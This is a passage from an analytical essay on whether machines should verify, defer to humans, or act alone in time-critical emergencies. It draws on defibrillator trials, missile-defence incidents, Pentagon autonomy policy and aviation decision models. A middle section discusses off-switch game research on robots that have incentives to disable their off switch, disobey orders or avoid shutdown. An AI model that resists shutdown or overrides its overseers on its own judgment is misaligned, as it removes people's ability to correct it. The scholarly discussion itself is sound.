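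Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average than Wald's, whether or not the hazard is real. This is the best theoretical argument for verification. It is also an argument against a fixed pause, which delays clear and doubtful cases equally, whereas Wald's test takes longer only on the doubtful ones.

The test also handles contradictory evidence sensibly. After three positive frames and one negative, two more positive frames are enough, whereas a rule that requires four positives in a row would start over and require four more.

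The calculation assumes that each scan is independent evidence. If the radar misreads a metal sign in one scan, it will probably misread it in the next, so a designer who ignores this will get more errors than the formula predicts.

Wald's original test has no deadline, so an ambiguous case can keep it running for a long time. With a deadline, the upper and lower limits meet at the last useful moment, because more evidence would no longer help and the machine has to choose using the probability threshold above. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) lists several studies of such problems. In one, Frazier and Yu considered an uncertain deadline and showed that, for a wide class of deadlines, the evidence the decision-maker should require falls steadily as time passes. In the more general problem that *Grab It Before It's Gone* analyses, however, the best limit may jump or reverse direction.

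The best rule also depends on whether an early decision is worth more than a late one. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines a reward that is the same for every detection made by the deadline. With normally distributed measurements, the best test never declares a detection before the deadline, since a large enough later measurement could still reverse the result. *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses* (2026) instead uses a reward that increases with the time remaining at the decision. For a single hypothesis, the best limit varies with time, and the test never declares a detection at the deadline, because no time remains to be rewarded.

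A car is closer to the second problem, because braking earlier can be gentler and leaves a margin if the car has misjudged the distance. A test that delays braking until the last moment, on the assumption that waiting does no harm, removes that margin.

### The MADIT-RIT trial

The best experimental support for built-in delay comes from medicine. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin, monitors the heart through a wire, and automatically treats dangerous fast rhythms. It can send a burst of rapid pacing pulses, which is usually painless, or deliver a shock.

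In ventricular tachycardia, the heart's lower chambers beat too fast. Some patients faint or die, but *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* notes that many episodes stop by themselves. In ventricular fibrillation, the lower chambers quiver and pump almost no blood, and the patient usually dies within minutes without treatment. The device can misclassify fast rhythms from the upper chambers as one of these. Treating such a rhythm is a false alarm, which cardiologists call inappropriate therapy.

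An analysis of the earlier MADIT II trial linked inappropriate shocks to twice the risk of death. But disorders of the heart's upper chambers caused more than 80% of those shocks, and patients with such disorders may already have been sicker. Researchers had to assign the settings at random to find out whether the treatment itself does harm.

Moss and colleagues did this in MADIT-RIT (2012), which followed 1,500 patients for an average of 1.4 years. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, funded the trial. The table gives the settings and the main results.

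| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at 170–199 beats per minute | 2.5 s | No treatment | 60 s |
| Wait at 200–249 beats per minute | 1 s | 2.5 s | 12 s |
| Wait at 250 or more | 1 s | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Patients with inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Deaths from any cause | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

The high-rate group did best, but its devices mainly ignored slower rhythms, so its result supports a higher threshold more than a longer wait. The delayed group is a better test of waiting, and it had about three-quarters fewer false alarms and a 44% lower risk of death than the conventional group. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) gives a plausible range for the change in risk of death, from a 70% reduction to a 2% increase. The delay probably did not increase deaths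 overall, and it may well have prevented some.

The trial also shows that many real emergencies end without help. The devices correctly used pacing for a dangerous rhythm in 18% of the conventional group but only 2% of the delayed group. Yet 4.5% of patients fainted in each group, and about as many needed a shock (4% and 3%), so most of the pacing in the conventional group seems to have treated rhythms that would have stopped anyway.

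It is less clear why fewer patients died. Shocks can injure heart muscle, but most of the inappropriate treatments that the new settings prevented were pacing.

Other studies had similar results. In PREPARE, longer detection and less aggressive settings reduced the share of patients who received a shock in the first year from 17% to 9%, without increasing fainting from abnormal rhythms. ADVANCE III compared devices that required 18 fast beats out of 24 with devices that required 30 out of 40. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* reports that the longer count led to fewer inappropriate shocks and no increase in fainting.

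*AHA*, Stuart's news report on MADIT-RIT, quotes an editorial by the cardiologist Bruce Wilkoff that recommended "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy". Wilkoff accepted that this would lead to "systematic underdetection of some important arrhythmias" but expected a net gain in survival. "Certainty" overstates what the trial tested. At 250 beats per minute or more, the delayed devices waited only 2.5 seconds, because a patient whose heart is beating that fast may not have time for a longer check.

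### Devices that waited too long

In *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators*, Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues (2017) describe ten patients whose devices worked normally but did not treat a lethal rhythm in time. Five died, four survived because someone shocked them with an external defibrillator, and one survived because their own device treated them after a delay.

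A 66-year-old man's device detected his fibrillation and charged for a shock. It then failed to sense several weak heart signals, so it measured the rhythm as slower than it was. After five slow intervals, the device classified the rhythm as normal and cancelled the shock. The fifth interval lasted 332 milliseconds, and his device counted anything longer than 315 milliseconds as slow. A trial of the same manufacturer's devices had used a threshold of 333 milliseconds. With that setting, his device would have delivered the shock. Paramedics restarted his heart 13 minutes after he collapsed, but he died of brain damage.

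An 87-year-old man's device had to count 32 fast beats in a row before treating the rhythm as tachycardia. Whenever it missed a weak signal, it recorded one slow beat and reset the count to zero. Uber's software similarly lost evidence whenever it reclassified Herzberg. Wald's test would have lowered the running total after a slow beat but kept the rest of the evidence.

Two safeguards interacted badly in a 41-year-old man who had received an implanted defibrillator the day before. The device counted some heartbeats twice, which set off an alert meant to detect a faulty wire. The alert then raised the number of fast beats required for treatment from 18 out of 24 to 30 out of 40. He needed two external shocks and, six weeks later, a heart transplant.

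Doctors had tested eight of the ten devices at implantation, and all eight had detected fibrillation reliably. In seven of the ten patients, the heart rate at which treatment could begin followed general guidelines, but no published trial had tested it on that manufacturer's devices. Thøgersen and colleagues found no such deaths among 6,414 patients who had received longer or more restrictive settings in trials. They concluded that the danger lay mainly in using one manufacturer's settings on another's devices, where the settings interacted with different counting rules.

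That reassurance depends on whether the trials' investigators noticed every such death. Monkhouse and colleagues (2026), in *When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, argue that failures often go unnoticed because hospitals rarely examine a defibrillator after the patient dies. Their London clinic reviewed 849 patients in 2020 and found no missed arrhythmias. When staff later examined data from 21 patients who had died, they found six whose devices had not delivered a shock during a dangerous rhythm. Reports of untreated arrhythmias to the US Food and Drug Administration also rose faster than the number of implants between 2019 and 2023.

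These data show that a review of living patients can miss the failures that matter most. But six out of 21 is not an estimate of how often defibrillators fail, because the clinic has more than 4,000 ICD patients, doctors are more likely to examine a device after a suspicious death, and a dying heart can go into fibrillation for other reasons.

Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2019) described the opposite bias in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, because patients never know when they have been spared an unnecessary shock, while a device that fails to treat a lethal rhythm leaves a detailed record. Both biases are plausible. Counting deaths from any cause in a randomised trial avoids both, because it includes every death, whatever the device recorded. However, a trial of 1,500 people is too small to detect a failure that kills one patient in several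 thousand.

Stiles and colleagues revised the recommended settings after reports of failures but kept the principle of waiting. For patients with no history of ventricular tachycardia, they recommend that, after an initial count of fast beats, Boston Scientific devices wait 12 seconds before treating rates from 185 beats per minute and 5 seconds before treating rates from 250. Alternatively, the devices can treat only rates of 200 or more, after 2.5 seconds. For Medtronic devices, they recommend requiring 30 fast beats out of 40 at 188 beats per minute or more. For Abbott devices, they warn that a rhythm on the border between two rate zones can take twice as long to detect, so a shorter count may be reasonable.

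Many doctors have not adopted settings this restrictive. Saleh, Arnold and colleagues found in *Contemporary adherence to therapy restrictive implantable cardioverter-defibrillator programming* that 68.7% of 1,815 European devices implanted between 2018 and 2022 did not meet the recommended standard.

Better sensing could reduce the conflict between the two errors. *Utility of using far‐field R‐wave signals* (Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2024) describes an Abbott algorithm that checks a second electrical signal when the main one may be missing beats. *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* (Matsumoto, Shimeno and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which the algorithm recognised that fibrillation had continued after a failed shock, and the device delivered another in time. This shows that verification can also catch fibrillation that might otherwise be missed,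 but one case cannot establish how often the algorithm helps.

### Fixed and scaled windows

MADIT-RIT supports a delay that shortens when there is less time to act. Devices in its delayed-therapy group waited 60 seconds at the slowest heart rates they treated but only 2.5 seconds at the fastest, and a faster rhythm usually leaves the patient less time before losing consciousness. Uber's delay, by contrast, was always one second, however close the car was to the pedestrian.

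With a fixed beat count, the wait is only slightly shorter for faster rhythms. Thirty beats take 9.7 seconds at 185 beats per minute and 7.2 seconds at 250. Clinicians can set a separate, shorter count for the fastest rhythms. *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy* describes devices that took about 9 seconds to detect a rhythm above 200 beats per minute. Above 250, they needed only eight beats, or less than 2 seconds, because blood pressure might collapse.

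The same idea works for a car. With the braking figures used earlier, a car at 54 km/h has a time budget of 2.4 seconds if a pedestrian comes into view 60 metres ahead, but only about 0.8 seconds at 35 metres. A fixed one-second check fits within the budget at 60 metres but makes a collision unavoidable at 35 metres. A check limited to a third of the budget would last 0.8 seconds at 60 metres and about 0.25 seconds at 35 metres. If no budget remained, the car would brake at once.

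A verification window scaled to the time left depends on the machine's estimate of that time, and the sensor errors that are a reason to verify can also corrupt the estimate. Thøgersen and colleagues describe a case in which a device missed some beats during fibrillation and measured a rate of 217 per minute, low enough that it still checked whether the rhythm was regular. The rhythm was irregular, so the device classified the fibrillation as a harmless rhythm and withheld treatment, and the patient died. Uber's software made a comparable error when it predicted that Herzberg would travel alongside the car, because that prediction implied no collision and therefore no deadline for acting.

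Heart rate is also an imperfect guide to how much time a patient has. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* points out that many other factors affect whether someone stays conscious, and explores asking the patient to confirm through a mobile app. A reply would be good evidence that there is still time to wait. If no reply came, the device would have to treat, since a patient who has fainted cannot answer.

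## The view that a human should make the decision

When a defibrillator prompts its patient to confirm an emergency, the patient can give it more information and can also refuse the treatment. Supporters of deferral want a person to be able to veto most decisions that could kill someone, and not only because sensors can be inaccurate.

People often have knowledge that the machine lacks. In Tempe, an attentive driver would have seen a woman pushing a bicycle across the road and known roughly where she would be two seconds later. The car's software would have kept making the same faulty predictions even with another second of lidar data.

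A person can also stop a machine that is correctly following the wrong instructions. Designers cannot write down everything they care about, so a machine can pursue a slightly wrong goal without any fault appearing in its log. A person with an off switch can stop the machine without first diagnosing the problem.

Many people also think a decision to risk a life should belong to someone who can answer for it. Courts, employers and bereaved families can demand an explanation from a person and punish one who was reckless, which they can't do to a braking algorithm.

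### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the argument about correction mathematically. A robot that takes its goal as given has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal once somebody turns it off. The paper shows that a robot that is unsure of its goal can have a reason to leave the switch alone.

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human. It tries to do what is best for the human but does not know U, only how probable each value is. The robot moves first. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

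A human who knows U and chooses rationally allows the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U or 0, whichever is larger in each case. Without asking, the robot can only choose whichever of acting and switching off is better on average. The gain from deferring is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the robot's probabilities. The gain is never negative. In every single case max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average cannot be smaller than either alternative. The gain is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might help but might also do harm.

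Suppose that U is +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a rational human | +10 | 0 | 7 |

Deferring gains 3 over acting, entirely because the human blocks a harmful action in 30% of cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that a free observation never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average. The human works like the perfect check described earlier, except that the human's check takes no time.

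The gain from deferring shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. If the action is good with probability 0.95, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5, so deferring gains only 0.5. If the robot is certain, deferring to a rational human gains nothing, and deferring to a fallible one can only make the outcome worse.

A machine with wrong beliefs may also be certain of them, so an off switch meant to protect against such a machine can't rely on the machine's own uncertainty to make it accept shutdown. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in describing the possible goals removes the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. A designer worried about that kind of error has to make the machine obey regardless of what it calculates.

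### What an emergency changes

The game assumes that an approved action is worth the same U as one the robot takes immediately, however long the human spends thinking. If the delay instead reduces the payoff by k in every case, deferring in the example is worth 7 − k, which is worse than acting immediately if k is greater than 3. For the robot that is 95% sure, the limit is 0.5. A machine that has correctly recognised an emergency therefore gains the least from a human's opinion when waiting for it does the most harm.

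(A delay may matter only when the action was worth taking. It can then reduce the value of a good action from 10 to about 5.7 before acting at once becomes better.)

The game also assigns a value of zero to doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this choice as "without loss of generality", which is mathematically correct because U can stand for the difference in value between acting and not acting. In an emergency, though, doing nothing can lead to a collision, and assigning it a value of zero can obscure that.

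Suppose a car may be about to hit someone. If the hazard is real, braking leads to a loss of 2 and carrying on to a loss of 12. If it is false, braking leads to a loss of 10 and carrying on to no loss. The loss of 10 is harsh, but it keeps the numbers the same as before. Braking is better by 10 if the hazard is real and worse by 10 if it is false, so this is the same game. But "off" now means an expected loss of 8.4, against 4.4 for braking at once.

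The default action when nobody answers can determine whether deferring to a human is worthwhile, even if the human always answers correctly. Suppose such a human doesn't always answer in time, and the car carries on if it hears nothing. Asking is then worth 7 times the probability of a timely answer, which is less than the 4 from acting at once if fewer than 57% of answers arrive in time. If the car instead brakes when it hears nothing, asking can't do worse than braking at once, as long as the wait itself does no harm.

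### When the human is wrong

Nobody is that reliable, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize. In their example, a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car is fairly reliable at choosing what to do and the toddler is not.

In the worked example, if the human judges both good and bad actions correctly with probability q, deferring has an expected value of 10q − 3 before any loss from delay. Acting at once has an expected value of 4. At 90% accuracy, deferring is worth 6. At 80% it is worth 5, so it is better than acting at once only if the delay loses less than 1 unit. At 70% it is worth 4, the same as acting at once. The robot was already right 70% of the time, so a human who is no more accurate adds nothing in this example.

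A human who approves everything is no use either, because they add delay but no information. If the human's answer does not depend on U, waiting is never worth more than the better of acting and switching off.

To describe ordinary human error, the paper uses a formula for the probability that the human allows the action:

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

A larger β means a less reliable human. With β at 5, the human allows an action worth +10 about 88% of the time but one worth +1 only 55% of the time, so mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. This pattern may be realistic for someone choosing a restaurant, but it describes an emergency poorly, because the stakes are highest there and the person has the least time to look.

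Wängberg and colleagues' *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot will do for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that its choice depends on only five statistics. This makes the theory more general, but a designer still has to find out how often real operators make mistakes under pressure.

Milli and colleagues' *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) looks at a robot that can disobey the orders it receives. When the human is not perfectly rational, a robot that works out what the human really wants can do better than one that follows every order literally, but this depends on a good model of what the human cares about. A robot whose model leaves out something important, such as comfort or the safety of bystanders, disobeys more often than it should. Irrelevant extra features make the robot more obedient, so the paper recommends a richer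 model for designers who would rather err toward obedience.

The paper also proposes a way for the robot to detect that its model is incomplete. A robot that has a complete model and uses one standard method of inferring preferences should nearly always obey a person's first order. If its calculations favor disobeying first orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should become more obedient. This could work for a car that learns about its owner over months, but an emergency usually provides one order at most and ends before the robot can learn from it.

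Milli and colleagues favour robots that eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but they accept that a car driving too fast in snow should let its owner take over. The owner has noticed a problem and is already acting. Letting a person intervene does not delay the machine, unlike stopping to ask. If human control means only letting people intervene, much of the case for it still holds in an emergency.

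Even a rational human can give the wrong answer when the machine has information the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds this information gap to the original model and finds that the best joint strategy sometimes has the machine avoid being switched off. For example, a car's radar might detect a cyclist behind a parked van while its supervisor sees an empty road and sensibly refuses permission to brake. The supervisor would allow braking if the car could share all its data, but explaining a radar track takes time. Limited communication between the human and the machine can even make the machine defer less, although it never reduces what they can achieve together.

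The same reasoning would let a machine override people because of a hazard that appears only in its own data. Supporters of deferral can fairly reply that the hazard may be a sensor error, and that the supervisor who sees an empty road then has the better evidence. Neither the machine nor the supervisor is right in every case, so which to trust depends on their records in similar situations.

### Patriot and the USS Stark

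Air and missile defence is a hard case for this view, because crews have only minutes or seconds to decide, and people have died both when crews fired at the wrong target and when they failed to fire at a real threat. Patriot, an American ground-based system, tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

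Early on 23 March, a battery destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry (2004), the computer classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado's flight path met the software's criteria, which covered missiles from around the world, not only those Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. Ten days later, another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

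The crew that fired at the Tornado had about a minute to decide, much longer than a driver has before a crash. But most of what they knew came from the computer that had made the mistake. Their main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace, and the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. They were in nearly the same position as the operator who always presses "confirm". According to the inquiry, if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed.

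That supports the case for waiting, but not for simply having a human decide, since humans did decide, but without independent evidence. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as part of an autonomous weapon. This seems right for Patriot, because the software's classification had largely determined the decision before anyone looked at the symbol on the screen.

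The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the operating method as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks. Iraq fired few ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even with a very low misclassification rate, Patriot was likely to hit a friendly aircraft eventually. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

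The opposite error killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark. On 17 May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet anti-ship missiles at the ship in the Persian Gulf. The Stark carried Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can find and shoot at incoming missiles by itself, but the crew had not set it to automatic. According to the US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, the crew tracked the aircraft well before it fired but did not treat it as a threat. Iraqi jets often flew over the Gulf to attack ships trading with Iran. A lookout saw the first missile only seconds before it struck, and the ship did not fire a shot.

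One reason to leave the gun off automatic was that Phalanx classifies targets by their speed and path and cannot distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Automatic mode also might not have saved the ship, because the gun was near the stern and the missiles came from ahead on the left, where the ship's own structure may have blocked its line of sight.

By the time the lookout saw the missile, it was too late to ask a human for permission. The officers' chance to decide came minutes earlier, when they could have challenged the aircraft sooner, turned the ship to give the gun a clear view, or switched the gun to automatic. For the Patriot crew, the last minute still mattered, and better information then might have saved the Tornado.

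### What responsibility requires

The best-known version of the argument from responsibility is in *Killer Robots* (2007), by the philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow argued that if a weapon chooses its own targets, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who could not foresee the choice, or the commander, who did not make it. He thought blaming the machine would be pointless. He concluded that using such weapons would be unjust, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

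Putting a human in charge of each shot seems to solve this, but only if that human could really have chosen differently. An operator with one second and one display can press a button without having decided much. If designers keep such a person in place mainly so that somebody is answerable, they obtain a culprit and no extra safety. (Tempe raised a similar worry, since prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.)

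People can instead be held responsible for decisions they make in advance, while they have time to think. The US Navy reprimanded the Stark's captain and the officer in charge of its weapons that night for how they had prepared the ship, although neither had fired at anyone. Similarly, a company can be held responsible for its braking software without an employee approving each stop.

One weakness of advance decisions is that circumstances can change after someone makes them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a hypothetical commander who sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks and break the laws of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target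 is responsible. This problem is much less likely to arise with a ship's gun that shoots only at fast objects heading for the ship. Advance approval is easier to defend when it covers a small area, a short time and a narrow class of targets.

### The Pentagon's exception for fast attacks

US military policy applies roughly this reasoning. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and updated it in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The updated directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), classifies weapons by which decisions they leave to the operator.

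| Category | Who selects the target | Operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Operator | Chooses the target or a specific group of targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Weapon can | Can intervene and stop an attack |
| Other autonomous | Weapon can | None needed after activation |

Moving from the first row to the second resembles moving from approval to veto in Sheridan and Verplank's levels. A weapon's category also depends on how a military chooses to use it. Just Security gives the example of Altius, a drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though its maker has said an operator must approve each attack.

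The directive requires designers to let the people who command and operate the weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment." It does not require a human to approve every shot, although many people believe it does. Most autonomous weapons must also pass two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before the military fields them.

The directive exempts some operator-supervised weapons from those reviews. The exemption covers local defence of installations and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", meaning attacks that leave little time to respond or use more weapons than the defenders can handle one by one. The weapons may select only equipment ("materiel") as targets, not people. The 2023 version has a similar exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Exempt weapons still need testing, legal review, trained operators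 and a way for those operators to intervene.

The policy accepts a veto instead of approval when approval would take too long. The operator must be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but this offers little protection if the engagement lasts two seconds. Restricting the weapon to equipment targets can also fail to protect people, because a weapon may mistake a crewed jet for a missile and kill the crew, as happened in 2003.

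The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, and adds that this does not mean "never engaging targets". If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, the default is for it to stop or ask the operator. That is sensible for a drone that has lost track of a convoy, but stopping could be fatal when the weapon is a ship's last defence against a missile, so the time and area limits for such a weapon need to be wide enough to let it finish.

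Critics disagree about what is wrong with the policy. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not define an "appropriate" level of judgment or specify who decides it. Just Security reports that the US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level varies with the situation. Vagueness can also make designers too cautious. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* describes an army colonel, responsible for developing defences against drones, who thought the policy forbade autonomy that it allowed without senior review.

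The directive's text may no longer be current. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. In a letter to the defense secretary on 12 June, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned that a rapid update could endanger American and allied personnel. According to Senator Gallego's office (2026), he also asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire.

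*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law and require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Weapons would need human supervision, a means of stopping them and a fail-safe that allows manual control. The bill would also create a register of failures and near misses, which could supply some of the missing evidence on how often operators catch or repeat a machine's mistakes. Its passage was uncertain that summer, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

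## The view that the machine should act when time is short

The Pentagon lets some defensive weapons fire without human approval because an attack could be over before anyone approved a response. Supporters of machine authority apply the same reasoning to any emergency that leaves too little time for a human to respond. Toshiyuki Inagaki, a risk engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, has worked out this argument mathematically, partly with Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the levels of automation.

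Under the principle of human-centred automation, a person always has the final say over the machine. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, accepts that the principle is reasonable but doubts that it is right on every occasion. He cites the engineer William Rouse's observation that people most need help when they have the least attention to spare for directing it. Someone with enough time to instruct and supervise an automatic aid could probably have done the job alone.

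Laboratory experiments partly support this view. Harris and colleagues found that when the workload changed abruptly, letting people decide when to switch on automation could work less well than letting the computer decide. Tired people often failed to switch it on at all. But in a study by Hancock and colleagues, people managed one of their tasks more efficiently when they made the decision themselves. Inagaki concludes that designers cannot settle who should decide from general principles and have to calculate the answer for each kind of emergency.

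### Engine failure on take-off

When an engine fails during the take-off run, the pilot must either stop on the runway or take off with the remaining power and come back to land. The choice depends on a speed called V1, which varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the conditions. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below V1 and otherwise continue, because from V1 onwards it may no longer be able to stop before the runway ends.

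The rule is simple, but the pilot has only a second or two to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide and close the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can feel like an engine failure, and the alert may be false. *Rejected Takeoff (OGHFA SE)*, a briefing on human factors for aircraft operators, describes an analysis of 74 rejected take-offs in which the aircraft ran off the runway. In some, the crew were unsure whether the aircraft could fly, or heard loud bangs they could not identify.

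Braking one second late can send an aircraft off the end of the runway. Suppose V1 is 72 metres per second (140 knots) and the runway is just long enough for the aircraft to stop if braking starts at that speed. An engine fails one second before V1, and the pilot takes two seconds to respond, so braking starts one second after V1. If the aircraft accelerates at 1 m/s² until then and slows at 3 m/s² afterwards, it needs about 97 metres more runway than it has and leaves the end at nearly 90 km/h.

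Inagaki compared the expected losses when the pilot decides and when the computer does. His model allows for false alerts, for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate, and for errors that do more harm at some moments than at others. He proved that neither should always have authority. The pilot should have it when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft has almost reached V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those points, who should have authority depends on the circumstances.

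The better decision-maker can change as time runs short, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 10% of alerts are false, and that a needless stop counts as a loss of 5 units and a stop that begins too late as a loss of 100. A computer that stops at every alert has an expected loss of 0.5 per alert. A pilot with time to check the instruments might recognise four out of five false alerts, which reduces the loss to 0.1. Near V1, though, the pilot may brake too late, and if that happens in more than about 0.4% of alerts, the computer is the better choice. The computer has not become better at recognising false alerts, but the pilot no longer has time to check the instruments.

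Trained professionals can hesitate in this way. In FLYING Magazine's *Rejected Takeoffs Reconsidered*, an airline pilot describes hesitating during a low-speed rejected take-off because of an urge to diagnose the problem first.

Designers could instead keep the pilot in charge and make the decision easier. An "engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "go" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it. Inagaki suggested displaying "Go" or "Abort" directly. In experiments he ran with Takae and Moray, however, decisions were less accurate with a better display alone than when authority could pass between the pilot and the computer.

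Aircraft designers already suppress some alarms during take-off. If an engine catches fire, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since V1. The delay avoids distracting the crew when they should normally keep going anyway, whereas Uber's software withheld an action while the chance to act was disappearing.

### Warning the driver or applying the brakes

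*Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) applied the argument to cars. In its first case, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does nothing. A computer monitors the road and the driver. If it classifies the situation as unsafe and detects that the driver is not braking, it can sound a warning or apply the brakes.

Let h be the probability that the computer recognises a real danger, n the probability that it correctly finds the driver not braking, and r the probability that the driver responds properly to a warning. The chance of preventing the crash is then

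warning: h × n × r

braking: h × n

Since r cannot be more than 1, automatic braking prevents at least as many crashes as the warning. If h is 95%, n is 99% and r is 70%, the warning prevents 66% of crashes and automatic braking prevents 94%.

The equations assume that the computer's two judgements fail independently, and that its warnings and brakes always work. If one fault could disrupt both judgements, a single joint probability would replace h × n. This would affect the percentages more than the comparison, because the warning would still depend on the driver as well. A more important assumption is that the car can still avoid the crash once its brakes come on. If it recognises the danger too late, h × n overstates the chance that braking will prevent the crash.

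False alarms are equally frequent in both designs, but a false stop can cause a rear-end crash, while a false warning mostly annoys the driver and weakens trust. Inagaki and Sheridan discuss this difference without putting it into their equations. Let p be the share of situations that are dangerous and f the rate at which the computer mistakes a safe situation for a dangerous one. Let L be the harm of a crash and C the extra harm of a false stop compared with a false warning. For drivers who are not braking, automatic braking is better overall if

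p × h × (1 − r) × L > (1 − p) × f × C

If one situation in a thousand is dangerous, f is 1% and the other figures stay the same, a crash has to be about 35 times as bad as the extra harm of a false stop to justify letting the machine act. If drivers respond to 95% of warnings, that ratio rises to about 210. The case for letting the machine act depends on how often drivers fail to respond and on the actual values of L and C, which crash records of cars with AEB can help to estimate.

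Letting the machine act can also reduce false alarms. The computer makes fewer mistakes if it collects more data and judges the situation at the last possible moment. A warning that late leaves the driver too little time to react, but automatic braking does not depend on the driver's reaction. A designer who wants the machine to verify before it acts therefore has a reason to let it act by itself.

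But people do not welcome every kind of machine authority. In the second case, a driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel, or block the manoeuvre. In theory, blocking prevents the most crashes. However, when Inagaki and two colleagues tested these ideas in a driving simulator, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were reluctant to accept blocked steering, even though the simulated computer never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people may accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. A stiffer wheel is a compromise, because a determined driver can still turn it.

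### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponder signals and recalculates every second how soon they will be closest. If they are likely to come too close, TCAS instructs the pilots to climb or descend, but the pilots have to carry out the manoeuvre themselves. The systems on two aircraft coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

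The German accident investigator reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders and radio calls in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Controller starts telling the crew to descend | – |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend; TCAS says "climb" | TCAS says "descend"; crew obeys about 2 seconds later |
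| 33 | Copilot points out that TCAS says "climb" | – |
| 29 | Controller repeats the order to descend | – |
| 22 | – | TCAS says "increase descent" |
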